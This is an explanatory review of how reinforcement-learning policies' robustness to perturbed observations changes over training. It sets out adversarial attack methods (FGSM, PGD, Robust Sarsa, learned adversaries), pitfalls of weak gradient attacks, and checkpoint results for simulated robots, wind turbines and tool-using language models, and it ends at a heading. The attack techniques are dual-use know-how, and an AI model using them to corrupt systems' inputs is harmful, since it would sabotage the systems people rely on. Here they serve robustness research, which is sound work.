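# How the Robustness of Reinforcement-Learning Policies to Perturbed Inputs Changes During Training

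## How is robustness to perturbed inputs defined, and how is it tracked during training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation of its environment, takes an action, and gets a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends, for example because a simulated robot has fallen over. The policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities of actions. Today it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode. Many algorithms discount the return by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. The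 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected discounted return.

Training alternates between collecting episodes and adjusting the parameters to make rewarding actions more likely. Engineers periodically save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. Average return typically climbs and then levels off. A policy counts as converged once its return has leveled off, although the return may still oscillate from one checkpoint to the next.

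A policy that scores well on accurate observations can fail when a sensor is noisy or someone tampers with the input. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this on four Atari games in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. Changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the return by half or more, even though the altered image was identical to the original once converted to the usual 8-bit format. They attacked only fully trained policies, so their results don't show whether the weakness is there from the start or develops during training. The answer depends a good deal on what one measures at each checkpoint.

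### The state-adversarial decision process

The usual formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, and the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues added an adversary to this model in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) to define the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the adversary ν shows the policy an altered state ŝ = ν(s) instead of the true state s. The altered state must lie in a permitted set around s. The policy acts on ŝ, much as a driver might act on a faulty satellite-navigation reading. The environment then applies that action to the true state s, which the adversary has not changed.

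The permitted set is usually a small box. With a perturbation budget ε, it contains every ŝ that differs from s by at most ε in each coordinate. Write B_ε(s) for this box. The clean return of a policy π is its expected return when it sees the true state:

$$J_0(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)$$

The worst-case return is the lowest value that any permitted adversary can bring about:

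$$J_\varepsilon(\pi)=\min_{\nu(s)\in B_\varepsilon(s)}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid \nu(s_t)),\quad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

For a fixed policy, the worst-case value of each state also satisfies a recursive equation:

$$V_\varepsilon(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B_\varepsilon(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_\varepsilon(s')\big]$$

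Only the policy receives the altered state ŝ, and the rest of the equation uses the true state. The term γV_ε(s′) lets the adversary do less damage now in order to do more later, such as by nudging a walking robot into a posture from which it will fall ten steps on.

For a neural network in a realistic task, researchers cannot compute this minimum exactly. Instead, they run a particular attack and record the return, which is an upper bound on J_ε because the true worst case is at least as bad. So if perturbed return rises between two checkpoints, either the policy has become more robust or the attack has become less effective against it.

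A policy can be vulnerable to perturbed inputs even when it doesn't use a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) show this with an agent that moves through a small grid with a goal and some traps, and stores its policy in a table. An adversary that can shift the agent's observed position by one square repeatedly drives it into a trap. A policy late in training might therefore be fragile because its network has become oversensitive, or because the behaviour it has learned leaves no room for error, and these problems have different remedies.

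### Disturbances of other kinds

Much of the literature uses "robustness" to mean good performance when the environment's physics changes, rather than when the policy's inputs are perturbed. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, has a separate module for each kind of change. One module corrupts observations. Another corrupts the action after the policy has chosen it, as a faulty motor would. A third creates a dynamics shift by changing the environment itself, for instance by lengthening a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5.

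Disturbing a robot's motion and disturbing its observations give the learner mathematically different problems. If an adversary with a fixed strategy pushes the robot, the learner still faces an ordinary Markov decision process, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because it sees the true state and can learn how the pushed robot behaves. If a fixed adversary alters the observations instead, the learner no longer knows the state for certain. Its problem becomes partially observable, and a memory of earlier observations can help. A policy that copes well with one disturbance may cope badly with the other. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish five sources of change (initial state, observation, execution of the policy, dynamics and reward) and likewise conclude that strong results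 under one do not establish robustness under the rest. None of the studies selected for their mapping had tested a change in the observation mechanism.

Noise during training also needs separate treatment, because it affects which parameters training produces, whereas a perturbation at test time changes only the score. Most algorithms randomise actions so that the agent explores, some practitioners add noise to the observations, and adversarial training exposes the agent to an adversary while it learns. Checkpoints from a run with noisy observations should therefore be plotted on a separate curve from checkpoints from a clean run.

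The return that training software logs by default often includes the effect of exploration noise. If the algorithm reduces that noise over time, part of the apparent improvement comes only from the reduction. Clean return therefore has to be measured separately, with exploration switched off.

### From random noise to learned attacks

Random noise is the simplest perturbation. Gaussian observation noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, regardless of the policy. The noise is unbounded, and about a third of the coordinates move by more than σ, so σ and ε are not interchangeable. Uniform noise between −ε and ε stays inside the box.

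Gradient attacks use the network's own slopes. The gradient of a function with respect to its input gives the direction in which a small change of input raises the function fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues carried over from image classification, takes one step of full size along the sign of that gradient:

$$\hat s = s+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s)\big)$$

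Here L measures how far the policy's output is from putting all its probability on the action it originally preferred, so raising L makes that action less likely.

A linear function shows why an FGSM step does so much more harm than random noise. If the output is w·s, the FGSM step changes it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Random steps of +ε or −ε partly cancel, so they change it by only about ε times the square root of the sum of squared weights. With d weights of equal size, the FGSM step changes the output about √d times as much as the noise does. That is a factor of about 3 for the 11 numbers that describe Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and about 168 for the 28,224 pixel values in a standard Atari input. Real networks are often close to linear over small distances.

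Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step, perhaps hundreds of times. Each time, it moves a short distance along the gradient, clips the result back into the box and recomputes the gradient at the new point. This finds better perturbations than a single step does where the network is nonlinear.

Both methods, in this form, are designed to change the action rather than to reduce the return directly. The maximal-action-difference attack, from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, does this explicitly by searching the box for the ŝ whose action distribution differs most from that of s, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence has its minimum at s, where the gradient is zero, so the attack adds random noise to its gradient steps to move away from that point. Its weakness is that the largest change in action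 need not be the most harmful one, since a hopping robot in mid-air, for example, can move its leg quite wrongly and still land.

To attack the return, one needs an estimate of the action value Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A network called a critic provides this estimate, and the attacker looks for the ŝ that makes Q(s, π(ŝ)) as low as possible. An earlier attack by Pattanaik and colleagues used a critic in this way, but a critic that is accurate for the actions the policy normally takes may have misleading slopes around them. The Robust Sarsa attack fits a new critic to the frozen policy. It trains Q(s_t, a_t) to match the reward plus the discounted value of the next state and action. It also penalises the critic for large jumps in value when the action changes slightly, which makes the slopes a better guide to actual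 losses in return.

Zhang and colleagues go furthest by training the adversary with reinforcement learning. Once the policy is frozen, it becomes part of the adversary's environment. The adversary's network takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the box before passing the altered state to the policy. The policy acts, the true environment advances, and the adversary receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Over enough episodes, an ordinary training algorithm teaches the adversary to choose perturbations for their effects several steps ahead. This training doesn't require access to the policy's gradients.

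Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks against the same converged policies for four simulated robots. The policies had been trained without an adversary, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The returns are averages over 50 episodes with perturbed observations and unchanged physics.

| Task (ε) | Clean | Uniform noise | Earlier critic attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
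|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The Hopper policy keeps two thirds of its return under noise and a fifth under the learned adversary. In Ant and HalfCheetah, the learned adversary made the robots run backwards, which produced the negative returns. The choice of perturbation can also change which of two policies scores higher. A second HalfCheetah policy, trained with a penalty on how much its actions change under small perturbations, scored 3,619 under uniform noise, while the plain policy scored 5,486. Under the learned adversary, the second policy scored 3,028 and the plain policy scored −660. The ranking of two checkpoints from a single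 run could reverse in the same way, so results under noise should not be assumed to hold under attacks.

### Three scores that can disagree

One can compute three scores from a clean return and a perturbed return: the perturbed return itself, the absolute drop (clean return minus perturbed return), and the retention ratio (perturbed return divided by clean return). The numbers below are invented to illustrate how these scores rank the checkpoints of one run.

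| Invented policy | Clean return | Perturbed return | Absolute drop | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very early checkpoint | 150 | 75 | 75 | 0.50 |
| Early checkpoint | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Late checkpoint | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 0.60 |
| Policy that ignores its input | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |

Each score ranks a different checkpoint first. The late checkpoint has the highest perturbed return, the early one has the best retention ratio, and the very early one has the smallest drop because it had little return to lose. By retention ratio alone, robustness fell by a third between the early and late checkpoints, but the late policy is still the better choice for a robot with a noisy sensor because it earns twice as much return there as the early one.

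The last row is a limiting case. A policy that acts the same way whatever it observes retains all of its performance when its observations are perturbed. An appendix to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives a small example. The policy that is optimal on clean observations has a value of 100, which falls to 0 under attack, while a policy that ignores its input has a value of 50 in both cases. Untrained networks often come close to ignoring their input. A retention ratio that starts near 1 and declines may therefore show only that the policy has begun to use its observations, which it must do to learn.

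The ratio also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Subtracting 900 from the return of every episode in the invented example doesn't change which policy is better, but the early checkpoint's return now falls from 100 to 0 under perturbation, and the late one's from 2,100 to 900. The early policy retains nothing and the late one 43%, which reverses their ranking. The absolute drop is unaffected by this subtraction, but unlike the ratio, it changes when all rewards are multiplied by a constant. When a return is negative, as it was for Ant, the ratio can't be read as the share of return retained. Early in training, when clean return is close to zero, a small error in measuring it can change the ratio greatly.

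One can also set a minimum acceptable return and find the smallest perturbation that pushes the return below it. Schott and colleagues define both kinds of measure for single decisions: the smallest perturbation that changes the output, and the largest change in output within a given perturbation limit ε. The perturbed return at the noise level expected in use is the most direct guide for choosing between checkpoints. The drop and the ratio help show how sensitivity develops, provided the clean return is reported with them.

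### When a weak attack makes a checkpoint look robust

An attack that follows gradients can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Huang and colleagues encountered this problem with deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate a value for each action and always take the action with the highest value. A slight change in the input almost never changes which action has the highest value, so the gradient of the policy's output is zero almost everywhere. FGSM applied directly to that output would leave the input unchanged, and the policy would look robust. For the attack only, the researchers converted the values into probabilities with a softmax, a function that gives higher values exponentially more weight. The DQN policies were then more susceptible to the attack than policies from the two other algorithms in the study.

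Attacking a policy through its softmax can distort comparisons between checkpoints. The gradient through the softmax scales with the probabilities of the actions not taken, which shrink exponentially as the action values move apart. With two actions, a gap of 20 gives the worse one a probability of about two in a billion. Past a gap of roughly 100, single-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. If training widens this gap, a later checkpoint could look more robust only because the attack has stalled. Attacking the difference between the two values instead avoids the problem.

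An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the illusion can be. The researchers trained image classifiers with either ordinary supervised learning or a reinforcement-learning rule that rewards correct guesses. They compared two six-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

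| Test | Supervised network, accuracy | Reinforcement-learning network, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| APGD-CE (PGD with adaptive steps) | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack (random search, no gradients) | 11.60% | 11.96% |

The two networks differ little in robustness under the other two attacks, although PGD alone suggests that reinforcement learning produced a far more robust network. Images perturbed using the supervised network also cut the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%. The supervised network does better against APGD-CE than against plain PGD, which suggests different attack settings, so only comparisons within a row are safe. The gradients explain why PGD failed to find harmful inputs that still existed for the reinforcement-learning network. On the supervised network, successive PGD steps pointed in similar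 directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-learning network, they tended to reverse, with a similarity of about −0.2, and the gradients were roughly a sixth as large.

Zou and colleagues tested single classifications, with no chain of states and actions, and compared two finished networks rather than successive checkpoints of one. The reinforcement-learning network had also trained for 2,000 passes through the data, and the other for 100. Whether gradients in control policies become less usable during training remains an open question. But the choice of attack accounted for almost all of an apparent advantage of fifty percentage points, so anyone who claims a trend across checkpoints based on one gradient attack has to rule out the same explanation.

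Some checks on an attack are easy to run. A targeted attack should do more harm than random noise of the same size. In the table of robot results above, the earlier critic attack fails this check because the Walker2d and HalfCheetah policies scored higher on average under it than under uniform noise. A large enough ε should ruin any policy that uses its input. Perturbations computed on the checkpoint being tested should work at least as well as those computed on a neighbouring checkpoint. If they don't, the attack has failed and the measured robustness is too high.

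### Measuring across checkpoints

A sound way to track robustness is to save checkpoints at fixed numbers of environment steps, including the untrained network, and evaluate each at several noise levels and budgets, starting from zero. Testing at a single level can mislead, because one checkpoint may do better than another under mild noise but worse under strong noise. Many implementations also rescale observations by a running mean and standard deviation that keep changing during training, so an ε fixed in rescaled units corresponds to a different physical disturbance at each checkpoint.

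The whole grid has to cover several independent training runs, or seeds, because results in reinforcement learning vary widely between runs. Running more episodes with one policy only reduces the uncertainty about that policy. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each set-up, ranked them by their lowest return under a group of quicker attacks, and reported the agent with median robustness. For curves over time, it makes sense to compute the change within each run before averaging, since runs learn at different speeds and an average curve can hide a decline that happens at different times in different runs.

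The attack must be refitted to every checkpoint. A critic trained on the final policy estimates the value of an action assuming the final policy acts afterwards, so its estimates are wrong for an early policy that would do worse from the same state. An adversary trained against the last checkpoint will tend to be least effective against the first, which makes early policies look more robust than they are. Each checkpoint should also get the same number of attack settings and the same adversary training time.

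Repeating this for every checkpoint takes a lot of computation. For each agent, Zhang and colleagues fitted 30 Robust Sarsa critics and between 100 and 200 learned adversaries, and kept the most damaging. At 100 per agent, testing ten checkpoints from each of five runs would require 5,000 learned adversaries. When they measured intermediate checkpoints, they used only Robust Sarsa. Keeping the lowest of many average returns also slightly overstates the damage, because the chosen adversary's average over 50 episodes is low partly by chance. Testing that adversary again on new episodes removes this bias. Picking the best of many checkpoints understates the damage for the same reason.

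## Does robustness rise or fall as training goes on?

In the best available measurements, agents that train against an adversary get higher returns under attack as training goes on, though with large setbacks. Ordinary training is harder to judge. Few researchers have tested its successive checkpoints on perturbed observations, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

### Agents trained against an adversary

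The most direct measurements are in an appendix by Zhang and colleagues, who tested five checkpoints of the agents that had generally proved hardest to attack. Training alternated between updating the agent against a frozen adversary and updating the adversary against a frozen agent. The adversary started out untrained, so the agent should have faced fairly harmless perturbations at first and more damaging ones later. The policy was a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations, and the training objective penalised large changes of action under small perturbations. Training lasted 10 million steps for Ant and 5 million for the other three robots.

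At each checkpoint, the researchers measured clean return and return under Robust Sarsa, the attack that fits a new critic to the frozen policy. The perturbations affected only the observations. The returns below are means and standard deviations over 50 episodes, and the retention ratios are calculated from the means.

| Task | Score | 20% of training | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
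| Hopper | Clean | 3,440 ± 11 | 1,161 ± 485 | 3,013 ± 584 | 3,569 ± 161 | 3,291 ± 600 |
| | Attacked | 716 ± 82 | 631 ± 51 | 1,089 ± 501 | 3,181 ± 634 | 2,244 ± 618 |
| | Ratio | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Walker2d | Clean | 989 ± 254 | 3,506 ± 174 | 2,203 ± 988 | 3,803 ± 726 | 3,842 ± 475 |
| | Attacked | 882 ± 269 | 1,744 ± 347 | 739 ± 531 | 2,550 ± 1,020 | 3,239 ± 894 |
| | Ratio | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
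| Ant | Clean | 2,634 ± 1,222 | 4,532 ± 106 | 5,007 ± 143 | 5,127 ± 542 | 5,393 ± 139 |
| | Attacked | 216 ± 171 | 1,903 ± 93 | 3,040 ± 241 | 3,040 ± 241 | 4,136 ± 149 |
| | Ratio | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| HalfCheetah | Clean | 4,525 ± 140 | 5,567 ± 138 | 5,955 ± 177 | 5,956 ± 181 | 6,300 ± 261 |
| | Attacked | 3,986 ± 564 | 3,986 ± 564 | 4,911 ± 923 | 4,571 ± 1,314 | 4,806 ± 603 |
| | Ratio | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

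In Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, return under attack ended at 3 to 19 times its value at the first checkpoint. In HalfCheetah it rose by only 21%, but it started much higher. The agents trained against a learned adversary and were tested against a different attack, Robust Sarsa, so they can't have improved by memorising the test attack. However, both attacks stay within the same small box around the true state.

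Clean return is a poor indicator of when this robustness develops. At 20% of training, the Hopper agent's clean return averaged 3,440, more than at the end, and varied little between episodes, but the same policy scored 716 under attack. Someone tracking only clean return might have stopped training there. By 80% of training, its clean return was just 4% higher, while its return under attack had more than quadrupled. The same lag was milder in Ant and Walker2d. Between 40% and 100% of training, their clean returns rose by 19% and 10%, and their returns under attack by 117% and 86%.

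Early in training, the adversarially trained policies were mostly no more robust than ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with the same kind of recurrent network but no adversary. The Robust Sarsa attack cut these agents' returns at the end of training to 811 in Hopper, 1,259 in Walker2d and 1,069 in Ant. Under the same attack, the adversarially trained agents scored lower in all three tasks at 20% of training. Low clean returns explain part of the shortfall in Walker2d and Ant, but the Hopper agent's clean return wasn't low. A likely reason for the early weakness is that the adversary had trained too little to produce perturbations much worse than random noise, though the experiment doesn't test this. By the end of training, the adversarially trained agents' returns under Robust Sarsa were 1.7 to 3.9 times those of the ordinary recurrent agents across all four tasks.

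HalfCheetah is the clearest case of a falling retention ratio, from 0.88 to 0.76. Clean return grew faster than return under attack, and the gap between them widened from 539 to 1,494 points. The final policy still earns more under attack than the first one did, so it would be the better one to deploy. (Walker2d's ratio also ends slightly below its starting value, but its first checkpoint could barely walk and had little return to lose.)

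The fall in HalfCheetah also depends on a doubtful number. The table gives that agent the same return under attack, 3,986 ± 564, at 20% and 40% of training, although its clean return differs by about a thousand points between the two checkpoints. It also repeats 3,040 ± 241 for Ant at 60% and 80%. Two separate tests of 50 episodes are very unlikely to produce the same average and standard deviation, so one entry in each pair is probably a copying error. This doesn't affect the overall trend for Ant, but if 3,986 belongs to HalfCheetah's 40% checkpoint, that agent's ratio at 20% is unknown, and from 40% onward its ratio rises slightly, from 0.72 to 0.76.

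The table appears to follow a single agent per task. The final returns under attack match those of the agent with median robustness among 21, and the ± figures describe variation between episodes of one policy, not between training runs. This matters most for the Hopper agent, whose return under attack peaked at 3,181 and then dropped to 2,244. Variation between episodes can't explain this 937-point drop, which has a standard error of only about 125. But the same agent's clean return had earlier fallen from 3,440 to 1,161 and recovered to 3,013, and Walker2d's return under attack more than halved between 40% and 60% of training before it recovered. Because returns swing this much and there are only five checkpoints, the peak at 80% can't be used to predict where another run would peak.

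Robust Sarsa is also the only attack that Zhang and colleagues tried on the intermediate checkpoints. At the end of training, it was close to the strongest attack they had. A learned adversary did more damage to the final Hopper and Ant agents, cutting their returns to 1,772 and 3,765, and less to the final Walker2d and HalfCheetah agents, which scored 3,663 and 5,058. No such comparison exists for the earlier checkpoints. The researchers also don't state in the appendix how many critics they fitted to each checkpoint. If they fitted fewer than the 30 they used for final agents, the early policies are weaker than they appear in the table, and the true rise is steeper.

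A policy that becomes more robust to one kind of perturbation may become less robust to another. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that policies adversarially trained against perturbations of bounded size can be less robust than ordinarily trained policies to natural changes that people can't perceive. The same trade-off could have developed in these four robots as they trained, and tests with Robust Sarsa alone would not have detected it.

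### When the adversary keeps changing

Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, followed controllers through repeated rounds of adversarial training and found much less steady progress. They simulated two wind turbines, one behind the other. The upstream turbine leaves a wake of slower air, and a controller can raise total power by turning that turbine slightly so that its wake misses the second. The controller relies on readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine orientation and power. An adversary adds errors to these readings without changing how the simulated wind and turbines behave.

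Each round lasted 250,000 steps. In the scheme that gave the best results, called the Arms Race, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary, and each new adversary against the latest controller. Quick and colleagues then tested every controller against every adversary, as well as with accurate sensors and with random sensor noise.

Performance with accurate sensors generally fell over the rounds. It dropped sharply to a low in round 4 and began to recover after round 6. The controller from round 6 performed poorly with random noise, and the one from round 9 performed poorly with accurate sensors. Quick and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The most robust controller came from round 7. Against the strongest adversaries from all the schemes, it produced at least 7.9% more power than turbines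 that simply face the wind, while a controller trained with random sensor noise lost as much as 39%.

An intermediate controller therefore did best, but the result may not repeat. The researchers chose the controller from round 7 based on its average score against adversaries from the same experiment, and they warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results. They also doubt that any of their schemes will converge, so there may be no converged policy to compare this one with.

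The sensor errors differ from a fixed-budget perturbation mainly in how they change over time. Each error starts at zero and can change by at most a tenth of its limit every 10 seconds, so it builds up slowly and persists, like drift in an instrument. The adversaries in the robot experiments could jump from one end of the allowed range to the other at every step. The limits for the turbines are also very wide. The error in wind direction can reach 10 degrees either way, while the true direction at the start of an episode varied only between 267 and 273 degrees, so an adversary can hide everything the sensor would normally reveal.

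Agents that play the video game Pong show a more regular trend, but against a different kind of disturbance, an opponent trained to beat them. In *Does DQN really learn?*, He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) froze each agent and trained a new opponent against it for six million steps. The fewer points the opponent then scored, the more robust they considered the agent. They tested agents that had learned by playing against earlier versions of themselves, taken after 0.5, 4 and 25 million steps under one training scheme and from the first, fourth and seventh generations under another. Later agents were consistently harder to beat.

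The frozen agents saw every frame accurately, and the opponent could move its paddle freely. A new opponent is therefore a change in the environment, with no perturbation budget. The study also tested an ordinary DQN agent trained for 45 million steps against the game's built-in opponent, nearly twice as long as the most experienced self-play agent in the test. A new opponent learned to reach the winning score of 21 against it within about one million steps. The DQN agent had perfected a shot that the built-in opponent can't return, and had needed little else. In this game, at least, long training did not make up for a lack of varied opponents.

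### Ordinary training

Few published studies plot return against both training time and noise level for agents trained without an adversary, and work from 2025 and 2026 on robots and language models has added few more. Studies that compare checkpoints of ordinary robot policies have mostly measured other things, such as how close an undisturbed robot comes to falling or how well it handles changed physics.

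Zhang and colleagues trained their ordinary PPO agents for 2 million steps, or 10 million for Ant. They remark that longer training may slightly improve clean return but has no effect on return under strong attacks, though they give no figures and don't specify how much longer they trained. Three of the adversarially trained agents had 5 million steps, so if the remark is right, the extra steps alone don't explain why those agents were more robust.

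If the remark is accurate, return under attack stays level late in training while the retention ratio drifts slightly down. But the remark is weak evidence against a late decline, because the finished policies were already doing so badly under attack. Under the learned adversary, none of the four kept a quarter of its clean return, and two ran backwards. The Hopper policy's return under that attack has a standard deviation of only 9, which suggests that the adversary made the robot fall in much the same way every time. Further weakening would be hard to detect in such a policy.

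Random noise would be a more sensitive test, since the same policies kept 66% to 93% of their clean return with it. But those figures are only from the end of training, and the remark about longer training doesn't cover random noise.

Gu and colleagues tested PPO on HalfCheetah with Gaussian observation noise at standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15. Return fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the agent had not trained with noise. This result concerns noise level and training conditions, not how robustness changes as training goes on. However, their benchmark lets users add noise during testing but not training, which is necessary for comparing checkpoints from ordinary training.

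Some before-and-after figures are available for language models. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to carry out tasks for users by calling software tools. They tested the models on customer service, deliveries, in-store services and travel, with and without noise. In the noisy tests, users may be vague, contradict themselves or add irrelevant details, and tools may return errors, truncated results or false information. The paper reports scores from before reinforcement learning and after ordinary reinforcement learning without noise. The retention ratios below come from those scores, using the results for GSPO, the training algorithm that the paper's own method builds on.

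| Test | 8B model, before | 8B model, after | 32B model, before | 32B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Airline | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Telecom | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Delivery | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| In-store | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Travel | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The success rate under noise rose in all twelve cases, by between 2 and 13 percentage points. The gap between the clean and noisy rates also widened in ten of them, which supports Chen and colleagues' point that the gains from ordinary training shrink under noise. But the ratio of the noisy rate to the clean rate shows no general trend. For the larger model, it never changed by more than 0.05. For the smaller model, it fell in Delivery and rose by about as much in the in-store tests. Its large rise in Travel means little, because the smaller model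 succeeded in fewer than 5% of those tasks even without noise.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the smaller model's Delivery scores during training. When trained without noise, the model kept improving moderately on both the clean and the noisy test. The model trained with noise increased its lead over that version as training went on, especially on the noisy test, and finished with success rates of 21.5% on the noisy test and 22.25% on the clean one, a ratio of 0.97. The timing is partly due to the method, which adds harder noise only once the success rate under noise is within five percentage points of the clean rate.

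So ordinary reinforcement learning did not make these models worse under noise, but this result may not carry over to robots. The models had already learned a great deal before this training began, so their starting point was very different from an untrained policy. Also, a vague customer or a false database reply has no size to compare with ε, and a change in how the user behaves arguably changes the environment as well as the input.

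Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowCoder-A1*, report a similar improvement in a language model that answers questions by querying a database. The share of attempts that found a correct answer, including those that recovered from a failed or empty query, rose steadily during reinforcement learning. However, these errors arose from the model's own queries and were not imposed on it. Invalid calls also became rarer as training went on, so later checkpoints probably had fewer errors to recover from.

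### Do higher scores bring larger losses?

One might also try to infer the effect of training by comparing algorithms. If policies with higher clean returns lose more return under noise, and training raises clean return, training may make policies more fragile.

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, found that better agents lost more performance when their inputs were perturbed. They compared four algorithms on simulated control tasks, with five runs of one million steps each. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards an agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. A variant called LZ-SAC also rewards sequences of actions that a file-compression program can shorten, and another, SPAC, rewards sequences that a neural network can predict from the preceding actions. The fourth, MIRACLE, favours individual actions that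 the agent already takes often.

After training, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the observations in seven tasks, at seven levels with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.5. LZ-SAC and SAC performed best without noise, but their returns fell to 28% and 30% of their noise-free values. LZ-SAC lost a larger share of its return than MIRACLE and SPAC did, but it still had the highest return of the four at every noise level.

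These agents trained for the same length of time, but their algorithms reward different things. In one walking task, for example, SPAC learned to hold one of the robot's actuators at a constant value. Such a policy depends less on its observations, which protects it from noise but may also lower its return when observations are clean. The objective doesn't change in this way during a single run of one algorithm, so the run's retention ratio need not fall as its score rises. Saanum and colleagues tested their agents at regular intervals during training, but only with clean observations. They also show that a two-legged walker's actions become more compressible as it learns. If more regular actions depend less on what the walker observes, its sensitivity to noise might even decline with training.

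### A test that saved checkpoints make possible

Researchers could study how robustness changes during ordinary training without training new networks, by using those that Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released with *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The collection covers seven algorithms on 55 Atari games, with at least three runs of each. For five of the algorithms, it includes the untrained network and copies saved after 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 hours of training, after 400 million and 1 billion game frames, on reaching a human-level score, and at the end of training. For the other two, DQN and a more elaborate version called Rainbow, it includes only the final networks.

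The noise test that Such and colleagues published with the collection compares algorithms, not stages of training. They added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to the images that the trained networks received in 13 games. They counted the score of random play as zero, which gives the retention ratio a sensible baseline. When they compared results relative to each algorithm's own clean score, they left out three games in which at least one algorithm did worse than random play even without noise.

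By that measure, algorithms that search for a policy directly lost less than those that estimate the value of each action. But the value-based algorithms scored higher overall, which the researchers acknowledge confounds the result. The comparison of SAC and its variants has the same problem. The researchers planned to repeat the analysis with the human-level checkpoints, so that all the networks would start from similar scores.

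The same checkpoints could be used to test the effect of training time. For one algorithm and one game, a researcher could run every saved network with the same noise, subtract the score of random play, and plot both the noisy score and the retention ratio against training time. Three runs per game are too few to conclude much about any single game, but 55 games should be enough to show whether a late decline is common or confined to a few. The human-level checkpoints would help separate the effect of training time from that of performance, because two runs of one algorithm that reached human level at different times would have similar clean scores but different amounts of training.

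The spacing of the checkpoints limits what such a study could show. Ten hours of training may cover very different numbers of frames in different algorithms, so the early part of the curve can only be interpreted within one algorithm. Checkpoints set by frame count can be compared across algorithms, but there are only two frame counts, and by 400 million frames many policies may already have stopped improving. The collection would also support tests with adversarial perturbations because it includes the networks themselves, so an attacker could compute gradients for each checkpoint.

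## Do intermediate policies outperform the converged one?

Intermediate policies often outperform the converged one, though the two most detailed comparisons of saved policies did not perturb the observations. In *Learning to Run a Marathon*, Gábrisch and Megyeri (2025) let undisturbed robots run until they fell. In *Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Ada, Ugur and Akin (2021) trained robots with one body and one set of physical conditions, then tested them with others. In both studies, the last policy was often not the best one. Only part of that result should carry over to noisy or altered observations.

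### Speed and distance before a fall

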